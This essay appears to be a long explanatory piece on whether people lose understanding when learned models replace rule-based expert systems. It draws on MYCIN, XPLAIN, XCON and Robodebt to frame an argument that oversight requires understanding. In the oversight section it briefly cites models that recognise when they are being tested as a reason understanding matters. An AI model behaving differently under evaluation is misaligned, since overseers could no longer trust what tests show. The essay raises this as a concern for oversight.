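# Whether people stop understanding the systems they rely on when learned models replace rule-based expert systems, and whether it matters

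## How an expert system and a learned model each reach an answer

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules that programmers wrote based on the knowledge of human specialists. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies, hospitals and laboratories tried them on work that had needed a trained person, such as diagnosing infections, working out the structure of molecules and configuring computers. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit data. Learned models have since taken over most of the tasks once planned for expert systems, and they do many things that expert systems never did, such as translating, writing software and holding a conversation.

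An expert system can print a trace, a record of the rules it applied, in what order and to what facts. A learned model has no such rules to list. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people therefore understand less than they used to, and whether a loss of understanding matters if the results are reliable. Much of the disagreement depends on how each kind of system gets from question to answer. A published consultation with a medical expert system and a neural network small enough to work out on paper show every step of this process.

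### A consultation with MYCIN

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organisms were probably causing a bacterial infection and which drugs to give against them. The original program had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, and the number had grown to almost 500 by 1978. Each rule has a premise and a conclusion. Rule 009, for instance, applies if the organism is gram-negative (one of two broad classes of bacteria distinguished by a dye test) and is a coccus, meaning a sphere. It then concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of .8, that the organism is *Neisseria*. The program stored the rule as a short expression in the programming language LISP. According to Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the team composed every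 rule from a library of about 60 basic expressions, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence without anyone writing an explanation for it.

A separate part of the program, the rule interpreter, selects which rule to try next. Suppose the rules are "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* contrasts two ways to use them. Forward chaining starts from the known fact A and derives B, then C. Backward chaining, which MYCIN mostly used, starts with C as the goal and looks for a rule that concludes C. That rule requires B, so B becomes the next goal, and the process repeats until it reaches a fact the user can supply.

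In MYCIN two procedures did this by calling each other. MONITOR checked the conditions of a rule one at a time, and when a value was missing, FINDOUT went to get it, from other rules or from the physician. Every consultation began with an attempt to apply Rule 092, whose first condition is that some organism requires treatment. At the start the program has no data on that. FINDOUT therefore retrieves Rule 090, under which organisms associated with significant disease require treatment. Whether an organism is significant depends in turn on rules such as Rule 038: an organism from a normally sterile site probably is. No rule infers the site of a culture, so the program puts that question to the physician. If a condition fails, MONITOR drops the rule, and the questions that its later conditions would have raised never appear. Almost every question on the screen thus has a particular rule behind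 it. (The exceptions are a few basic questions that the team moved to the front, because physicians were annoyed when these came late.)

In the dialogue that Scott and colleagues printed, the physician has answered fourteen questions about a patient and ORGANISM-1, a bacterium from a blood culture. Question 15 is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the physician responds by typing WHY.

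MYCIN restates the query in full to show how it has interpreted that one word, then prints its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism. It then prints Rule 037, separating the conditions it has already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence, .1, that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

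The physician types WHY again, and the explanation moves up one level. The category helps determine the organism's identity through Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of its category on oxygen use and growth pattern, and gives evidence of strength .9 for each member that matches.

The HOW command works in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its source. When a user asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the user asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the question number, 11.

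The program can produce these answers because it builds a history tree during the consultation. Each node represents a goal and records the number of any question the program asked to reach that goal, the rules it tried, whether each one succeeded, and which condition failed if it did not. When a rule requires a value that the program lacks, finding that value becomes a new goal in a node below. In the printed example, the top goal is to find the identity of ORGANISM-1, for which Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded. Below it is the category, with Rule 037, and below that is the hospital question, with a note that no rules exist for inferring the answer. The program answers WHY by reading up the tree and HOW by reading down it. It also keeps a separate record of the source of each value, so it can tell a fact that the physician typed in from one that Rule 027 supplied.

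The tree also records failures, so a physician could ask why MYCIN had not drawn a particular conclusion. In another exchange, the user asks why the program ruled out *Streptococcus*. MYCIN cites Rule 033, the only rule that could have led to *Streptococcus*, and explains that the rule failed because it requires the organism to be a coccus and MYCIN had already recorded it as a rod.

### Certainty factors

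The decimals in the dialogue are certainty factors, numbers from −1 (the hypothesis is disproved) to +1 (it is certain). The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its factor. Physicians could qualify their own answers on a scale from −10 to 10, which the program divided by ten. Shortliffe explains that whole numbers were easier to type and discouraged people from reading the figures as probabilities.

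For a rule with several conditions, MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the factor of the rule. A condition at .2 or below counts as false. Rule 037 makes a convenient example. Suppose the physician reported the stain and the rod shape without qualification and now answers "no" to question 15, also without qualification. Those three conditions count as 1. The remaining condition, that the organism is facultative, stands at .8, because Rule 027 gave it no more than that. So:

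weakest condition = min(1, 1, .8, 1) = .8

certainty of Enterobacteriaceae = .8 × .8 = .64

If another rule supports the same hypothesis, the program combines the two contributions *X* and *Y* as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty. A further rule worth .5 would raise the .64 to .64 + .5 × .36 = .82. The order of the two rules does not affect the result. In one of the printed answers, the running total for the hypothesis that the organism is *E. coli* was .55 after Rule 084 and .74 after Rule 003, which implies that Rule 003 contributed about .42.

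Anyone can check this by hand, but it is harder to say what the .74 means. David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. Although MYCIN's rules were readable, a physician, or even the people who had built the program, could follow every step to .74 and still be unable to say what it measured.

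### A neural network worked by hand

Most current learned models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that multiply, add and pass on numbers. A small network can illustrate this with a simplified version of the question that Rule 037 addresses, which is how likely a gram-negative rod is to belong to the Enterobacteriaceae. The network has two inputs. One is 1 if the organism is facultative, the other is 1 if the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and each is otherwise 0. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units. Each multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit multiplies and adds again, using the hidden units' results, and the logistic function converts the total *z* to a number between 0 and 1.

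The weights here are arbitrary. For a facultative organism from outside the hospital (inputs 1 and 0), the whole computation is as follows.

| Quantity | Arithmetic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 1.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Total *z* | −1.2 × 0.7 + 2.1 × 1.7 − 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Output | 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.33) | 0.79 |

The table is as complete a trace as the history tree, with all nine parameters and all six multiplications in order, but it is useless for answering WHY. The output is 0.79 because *z* is 1.33, which is largely because hidden unit 2 has the value 1.7, which is because someone set a weight to 1.9. The organism being facultative raises both hidden units, one of which pushes the output down and the other up, so nobody can point to the line where this fact counts in favour. A microbiologist who thinks Rule 027 is wrong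 can give a reason, but can't dispute the 1.9 in the same way because it isn't a claim about bacteria.

A network's behaviour does not determine its individual weights. Multiplying the parameters of hidden unit 1 by ten, giving 9, 6 and −2, and dividing its outgoing weight by ten, giving −0.12, changes every weight attached to that unit but leaves the network's output exactly the same for every possible input. Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, writes that a trace of MYCIN's rules may or may not inform a developer or a user, but a set of weights in a multi-layer network "is unlikely to be informative to anyone".

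This network is small enough to understand by trying all four possible inputs. A facultative organism gets 0.79 if the infection came from outside the hospital and 0.39 if it came from inside, and an organism that is not facultative gets 0.20 and 0.13. Anyone can read a correct rule from these outputs, which is that the organism is probably Enterobacteriaceae if it is facultative and the infection came from outside, and probably not otherwise. This is a real gain in understanding, but the table of multiplications does not help anyone find the rule, and trying every input soon becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no inputs give more than a billion cases.

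Training sets the weights, starting from random values and a collection of cases with known answers. Suppose the organism in the example did belong to the Enterobacteriaceae, so the output should have been 1 but was 0.21 too low. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to shrink the error, then moves each one slightly. The weight of 2.1 on hidden unit 2 would typically change by the step size times the error times the unit's value: 0.1 × 0.21 × 1.7, or about 0.036, which makes the new weight 2.136. The program repeats this for case after case, often many millions of times, until the errors stop shrinking. People write the training program, choose the data and decide how many units there are, but no specialist judged that 2.136 was the right weight, as one did when deciding that Rule 037 deserved .8.

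Large models work on the same principle, but their calculations are much longer and their inputs don't stand for named concepts. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses each one once performs 100 billion multiplications, which would take a person about 3,200 years to read at one per second. A language model repeats this process for every fragment of a word it produces. In the small network, an input stood for "facultative", whereas a large model starts from the brightness of single pixels or from numerical codes for pieces of words, and nobody has labelled the thousands of units between the inputs and the output.

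### What opacity is

Philosophers called this "opacity" before large neural networks were common. Beisbart (2021) traces their interest in the opacity of computation to the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow in practice.

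*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes two forms of this inability. A person may lack access to the steps, for example because the machine discards them as it goes. Or a person may have every step but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all against some set of rules in the time available. A long simulation is opaque even to its author, but a program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who knows the hardware, because that person can justify each step.

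Whether the hand-worked network is opaque by this test depends on which of its elements count as relevant. Humphreys notes that this varies with the kind of process, and that a step in a proof may be essential to one reader and trivial to another. If the relevant elements are the network's multiplications, opacity is only a matter of length, and this network is transparent because a person can check every step in a minute. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, since the steps contain no usable reason. If the relevant elements also include whatever makes these weights a good guide to bacteria, the network is opaque to anyone who looks only at its trace. Large learned models are opaque on either reading. It seems best to allow for both readings and call a system opaque to people when they cannot know or survey the steps that matter to why it gave its output.

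Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, regards such opacity as a symptom of poor software engineering. In a well-designed program, he argues, the parts are separate modules, so people can find and correct errors module by module. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself hides detail from the people who use a module. Whoever is right about simulations, Newman's remedy requires parts that somebody designed. MYCIN fits that requirement fairly well because its team deliberately kept the rules modular, but training a model doesn't produce designed parts.

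People also call systems opaque for reasons unrelated to length or weights. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep systems secret to protect a business or to stop people from gaming them. Most people lack the training to read code. And some learned models, at the scale that makes them useful, work in ways that even experts with full access can't understand.

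A system can be opaque because it is secret, because people lack the training to read it, or because of its scale, and these problems have different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose a program, and a university can teach people to read it. MYCIN could have been opaque to a patient who hadn't seen its rules, or who had never heard of gram staining and so got little from Rule 037, but disclosure and some instruction would have fixed that. Neither helps much with scale. When a company publishes all the weights of a large model, they are no longer secret, but the trained engineers who download them still have to make sense of the 100 billion multiplications. Complaints about "black boxes" often fail to distinguish these problems, and evidence that disclosure or training helps with one of them doesn't show much about the others.

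### Who understands, and what

People can "understand" a program in several senses. They may understand a decision, meaning they know why the program produced a particular output. They may understand the system, meaning they know how it works in general and so roughly what it would do with other inputs. Or they may understand the domain, the part of the world that the system deals with.

A person can easily have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A physician who has read MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW understands its decision fairly well, but may know nothing about the procedures MONITOR and FINDOUT. A programmer may understand the system without knowing why gram-negative rods from outside a hospital tend to be Enterobacteriaceae. A microbiologist may know exactly why without ever having used a computer. Reading a rule doesn't supply the reason for it either. William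 Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the system's rules rested on deeper knowledge of disease that they did not state.

Engineers know how a learned model's units compute, how training adjusts its weights and how it scored on its tests. But they mostly can't explain why it gave one output and not another, or predict what it will do with an unusual case. The science of the domain may be well developed, or there may be none if the model has picked up a regularity that nobody knew about.

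It also matters who understands the system. Preece notes that even early work on expert systems recognised that developers wanted explanations to help them find faults, while users wanted grounds for trusting a conclusion. Most users of most technology understand very little of it. Few passengers, for example, could explain a jet engine. Users' lack of understanding alone is therefore not a very pressing worry about learned models, since it applies to nearly everything people have relied on for a century.

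In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave what is still the standard account of why such reliance can be rational. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but has no evidence of his own for either. He proposes that a layperson B can have good reasons to believe something if B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe it. B's belief can be rational even if B cannot carry out the inquiry, judge A's evidence, or even understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each of them can check only a tiny part of what is known.

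This account has a condition, however, because an appeal to authority can pass along a justification but cannot create one. B may rely on C, who vouches for A, and the chain can be long, but for the whole chain to be sound, "it must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence".

A physician who accepted MYCIN's conclusion without typing WHY was relying on a chain of this kind, which ran through the program to the specialist who had supplied Rule 037. That specialist had, or was supposed to have, evidence about which bacteria cause infections outside hospitals. HOW and WHY let the physician trace part of the chain, to a numbered rule that a specialist could defend or to an observation that the physician had typed in. Division of labour doesn't break such a chain. No single person understands all of a large scientific project, but every part has somebody who understands it, and Humphreys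 distinguishes this from the opacity of computation.

When a large learned model gives the same verdict, the physician relies on the hospital, the hospital on the manufacturer, and the manufacturer on its engineers. The engineers have evidence, possibly very good, that the model has usually been right. In Hardwig's terms, they have what B has, a reason to think that A knows what he is talking about. Nobody is in A's position of having the reasons for this verdict on this patient. In ordinary dependence on experts, somebody is in that position, so the comparison with jet engines doesn't resolve the problem.

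One could reply that the missing A is the program. Humphreys comes close to this when he writes that many sciences now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". Another reply is that A is not needed. Durán and Formanek argue that evidence of reliability can justify belief in a result even when no human can survey the steps. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's sharp distinction between B's reasons and real evidence. If the word of a reliable expert is evidence, then presumably the output of a reliable model is too, and the two cases differ less.

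Some of the gap remains when somebody objects to an answer. Hardwig allows that a layperson may hit on a devastating objection to what an expert believes, but he adds that only a person with the same expertise can accurately assess that objection. A physician who doubted MYCIN's conclusion that an organism was facultative could take Rule 027 to a microbiologist. A physician who doubts one verdict of a large learned model can ask a microbiologist for an independent opinion on the patient, or ask the engineers how often the model is wrong. But unless methods for looking inside networks supply an answer, nobody can tell the physician whether the model based that verdict on good reasons.

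## How well people understood the rule-based systems

Moving to learned models reduces people's understanding only if they understood the older programs. Researchers who built expert systems examined that question closely in the 1980s, and several found that people understood the programs much less than the readable rules suggested.

### The case that there was understanding to lose

Building an expert system forced specialists to put their knowledge into words, which anyone else who knew the subject could read and disagree with. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes this knowledge as the source of most of the interesting behaviour in many such programs.

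This also made errors easier to locate. If the program reached a bad conclusion, its trace led to particular numbered rules, and the team could change one and run the case again. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote in a pharmacy journal that infectious disease experts could easily update and correct MYCIN's knowledge base. Learned models have no equivalent rules that people can look up and edit.

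Physicians seemed to want this kind of openness. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) asked 146 of them to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They gave the highest rating to the statement that it should be able to explain its decisions.

| The system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
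| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The gap between 1.42 and −0.45 means less than it seems to, because the low-scoring statement was that a system should *never* be wrong, which physicians don't expect of their colleagues either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as accurate as a human expert if it could also explain itself. They did not ask anyone to choose between a program that explains itself and a more accurate one that doesn't.

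The sample was also rather unusual, since 85 of the 146 physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians. Still, the physicians' demands barely differed between specialties or between academics and private practitioners, and their order of importance stayed the same after the course. The survey is decent evidence that these physicians wanted explanations, but it can't show whether MYCIN's explanations satisfied them.

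### What a rule leaves out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about why he could not understand one of its simplest rules. The rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

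*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains why MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug accumulates in growing bone through a chemical process called chelation and permanently discolours the teeth, so physicians avoid it. MYCIN stored the child's age and the conclusion not to give tetracycline, but none of the steps between them. A user who asked for an explanation would get an accurate trace of the rules MYCIN had applied, but not the reason this rule is correct.

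This is a practical problem because someone who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to ignore it. A physician who knows that tetracycline stains children's teeth may still prescribe it for an infection that could kill the child. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or be fatal.

Clancey also describes cases that no rule covered. A form of meningitis that people normally caught in California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among patients who had not travelled, because unusual winds had carried the organisms there. A physician who understands how the infection spreads can account for these cases, but a program that only associates the disease with visits to the valley cannot.

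Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. He had expected students to learn mostly from MYCIN's explanations, and was surprised by how little the explanations could teach them. The missing reasons matter because they help a student remember a rule, adapt it and combine it with others.

No explanation can include every reason. Explaining how chelation works, for example, would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, and most people don't need to be told why black teeth are undesirable. How much a rule leaves out therefore depends partly on the reader. A pharmacologist may supply the missing steps without noticing, which is perhaps why the rules looked so transparent to the specialists who wrote them.

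### Strategy hidden in the order of the clauses

The tetracycline rule lacks a reason. Rule 543, the steroids rule, shows that the program's way of working through a problem was also hard to see. It has four conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4) and, more weakly, for other bacteria. The justification is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

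Only the fourth condition has much to do with that argument. The first three determine when the program considers it, and their order matters because MYCIN checks conditions from top to bottom. It establishes whether the patient has meningitis before checking whether the meningitis is bacterial. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy, and medical teachers explain it to their students. MYCIN can't explain it because the strategy exists in the program only as the order in which an author listed the conditions.

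Rule 535, the rule about alcoholism, starts with the same three conditions and then requires the patient to be over 17 before it considers alcohol. The age condition prevents the program from asking whether a small child drinks. It isn't evidence about bacteria, but it is written like any other condition.

MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in numerical order, which was simply the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the questions move from surgery to crowded housing, alcohol, hospital-acquired infection and eventually burns. A student watching this would reasonably assume that an expert had chosen the sequence. Some of it reflected medical judgment and some was an accident of data entry, but the trace recorded both in the same way.

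Even the builders had trouble working out what individual conditions in the rules were for. Clancey and a colleague needed many hours with the original authors to do this when they reorganised the rules into NEOMYCIN, a new program that kept strategy separate from medical facts. One rule about protein in the spinal fluid was a table of certainty factors for four kinds of meningitis across five ranges of values. An expert summarised it by saying that a low value suggests a virus and a high one suggests bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. A physician new to the project would have had to work out that principle before changing the table.

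### Experts who could not justify their own rules

The specialists could not always supply the missing reasons. Clancey reports that physicians whom the team asked to justify rules they believed and followed "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not describing steps they consciously took. He concluded that experience had taught them shortcuts, and that in some cases they might never have learned the underlying causes.

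Some of the reasons people did give for rules were false. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biological research had since discredited this explanation, but the rule still worked and the explanation still helped students remember it. People could evidently have a satisfying reason for a correct rule without understanding the rule.

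This weakens the comparison with Hardwig's chain of experts, which has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The specialist behind a MYCIN rule often had evidence, but it could be a record of cases in which the association held, which is the kind of evidence engineers have for a learned model. The certainty factors were even less clear. Clancey notes that in causal rules they generally combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it in treatment, so a .4 might partly reflect the danger of missing an organism.

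People's understanding of expert systems was incomplete, but it may still have been better than their understanding of learned models, because they could add to it by asking questions. Doctors knew why tetracycline harms children's teeth, and Clancey could find out. He also wrote a small program that restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. It included the explanation that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. He could do both because each rule was about something in medicine and its authors were available for questions.

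As a newcomer, Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought an accurate label would have described the rules as the team's representations of what three named physicians knew.

### An attempt to record the reasons

One obvious remedy was to write down the missing reasons behind a program's advice. William Swartout tried this at MIT with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous even slightly above the right dose. The program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug.

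*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows what the original digitalis program could explain. When it requested the patient's calcium level and the user typed "why?", it replied that it was trying to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. It contained no information about why calcium mattered when giving digitalis. The programmers had needed that information to write the program, but the program could run without it. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked for this kind of reason, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose.

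In Swartout's new system, XPLAIN, a person supplies two collections of knowledge instead of writing the advice program directly. The first contains facts about causes. For example, high calcium, low potassium and excess digitalis all make parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the beat, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The second contains general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug.

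An automatic programmer then looks for facts that fit the principle. It finds calcium and potassium, writes the code to check each, and records how it got from the principle to the code. When a user asks why the new program needs the potassium level, the system uses this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis can disturb the heart in the same way, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the system has already given this explanation, it gives a shorter one for calcium and points out the similarity.

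The most persuasive result was an error that the exercise exposed. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that myxedema did not fit the principle that covered the other conditions. The team went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The old program could have printed a perfect trace of the multiplication without anyone noticing that the reason for it was wrong.

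This is good evidence that recording reasons helps developers find mistakes, although it is only one case. Swartout did not test whether physicians made better decisions with the new explanations. XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the old advisor, but it couldn't explain some of the constraints on its own programming. Experts also now had to supply causes and principles as well as conclusions. Swartout thought it would be harder for a program to recover the reasons from finished code, because it would need a body of knowledge about as large as XPLAIN's and the code could be ambiguous.

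Robert Neches, Swartout and Johanna Moore took the idea further in 1985 in their Explainable Expert Systems project. They argued that the same missing design knowledge made expert systems hard both to explain and to maintain. By then, maintenance had become a serious problem for the best-known commercial system of the period.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

XCON configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from many components, and the program worked out which parts an order needed and how they fitted together. It began as a research program called R1, developed with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, and went into use in 1981.

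*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that Digital's XCON program grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 60 changed rules a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to modify, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

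Any engineer at Digital could presumably read one of XCON's 6,200 rules, but it was hard to know how changing it would affect the other 6,199. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) points out that whoever writes a rule-based system has to anticipate how each rule will interact with every other, and that new knowledge can interfere with old knowledge in ways that are hard to fix. The rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Like a large learned model, XCON was therefore opaque in the sense that it had too many relevant steps for a person to survey.

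Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the project split the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise. Each module then had a person who knew what it was for, but the upkeep was expensive. Wright and colleagues had built a configurator for AT&T's telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's products. They wrote the product knowledge as descriptions, which the software checked for contradictions. They found that product experts could read these descriptions with a little help. Large bodies of written knowledge could therefore stay manageable, at least where engineers had designed the thing the knowledge described.

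### Why MYCIN never entered clinical use

MYCIN was kept out of hospitals for reasons other than poor advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists rated all ten without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

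The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism, as did four of the human sets of prescriptions. The study included only ten cases, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by just 52 favourable ratings to 50, so the results don't establish that it was better than specialists, though they make it hard to argue that it was worse.

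MYCIN performed about as well as experts and could explain its reasoning, the feature physicians said they wanted most. Yet no hospital ever used it routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN team, gives mostly mundane reasons. Physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The researchers had also lost interest in clinical trials. They stopped updating MYCIN in 1978, and within about five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge obsolete.

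The team never tried the program in a clinic, so its fate is weak evidence of how much physicians value explanations, though it does show that explanations weren't enough to bring the program into use. ONCOCIN, a successor that advised on cancer treatment, replaced a form that physicians already had to fill in, and using it took five to seven minutes. It went into limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in 1981.

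### Why the approach gave way

Few if any diagnostic programs were advising physicians by 1987, according to Schwartz and colleagues. Rule-based systems had done better in industry, where they diagnosed faults in telephone lines and planned maintenance at power stations. These were narrow subjects, and a missed fault in a telephone network does less harm than a missed diagnosis. But in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) called their system one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. They had not counted the others, but their remark suggests how large the gap between demonstrations and daily use seemed at the time.

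The approach was hard to extend for three reasons. Getting knowledge from specialists took long interviews, and Clancey found that they often couldn't say why they did what they did. The programs were brittle, meaning that they failed on cases just outside what their builders had foreseen, such as the wind-borne meningitis. Someone also had to keep revising the rules for as long as the program was in use.

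Learned models largely avoid the need for experts to explain how they make decisions. They learn from examples with known answers, and a radiologist can label a scan without being able to explain how she recognised the tumour. They are also much better than rule-based systems at tasks like recognising images and speech, for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. Learned models also have problems with unfamiliar cases and still need updating, but developers can retrain them on new data without working out which of 6,200 rules to change.

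Developers therefore had good reasons to abandon written rules, and those reasons had little to do with whether understanding is valuable. They also gave up less understanding than it seemed, because a trace of the rules a program had applied often left people without an understanding of the domain. Schwartz and colleagues thought the remedy was more understanding, and wanted programs that reasoned about the causes of disease. They considered it obviously unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program that could not explain its conclusions.

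### Robodebt

People may also understand a readable rule perfectly well and still not correct it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated a rule that takes one sentence to state, though the scheme was not an expert system like MYCIN. To check whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits, the government divided their yearly income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year.

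Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging yearly income was wrong for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Their yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real scale), using the average would show an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would appear to owe A$2,600 despite owing nothing.

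No one needed a trace or technical training to find this mistake. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against his decisions, which were unpublished, and kept sending debt notices. Recipients who objected had to disprove the figures themselves, sometimes with years-old payslips.

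The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The rule's simplicity did help once a challenge reached the Federal Court in 2019, because the government conceded that averaging could not support the debt in question. Its own lawyers had raised the problem nearly five years earlier.

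## The argument that oversight requires understanding

Australian officials could read the Robodebt rule and still did not correct it for years. Understanding a system therefore doesn't guarantee oversight, which is people's ability to notice that a system is wrong or unsafe and to correct, overrule or stop it. Critics of learned models usually make the converse claim, that people can't have oversight without understanding. Their argument goes roughly like this:

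1. People should let a system make decisions that can do serious harm only if they can oversee it.
2. Oversight includes noticing errors that do not show up in the system's measured results.
3. To notice those errors, somebody has to understand why the system produces the outputs it does.
4. Nobody understands this about large learned models.
5. So people should not let large learned models make decisions that can do serious harm.

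Few people dispute the first two premises, and the fourth is roughly true for now, although researchers have made some progress in looking inside networks. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Computational reliabilists such as Durán and Formanek reject it because they think evidence of reliability is enough. Defenders of the premise point to errors that good scores conceal, to systems that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and to models that can recognise when they are being tested. Another argument is that people have a right to reasons for decisions about them, even when the decisions are correct.

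### Errors that good scores conceal

In the mid-1990s, Gregory Cooper and colleagues, including Rich Caruana, compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the original team decided against its most accurate models.

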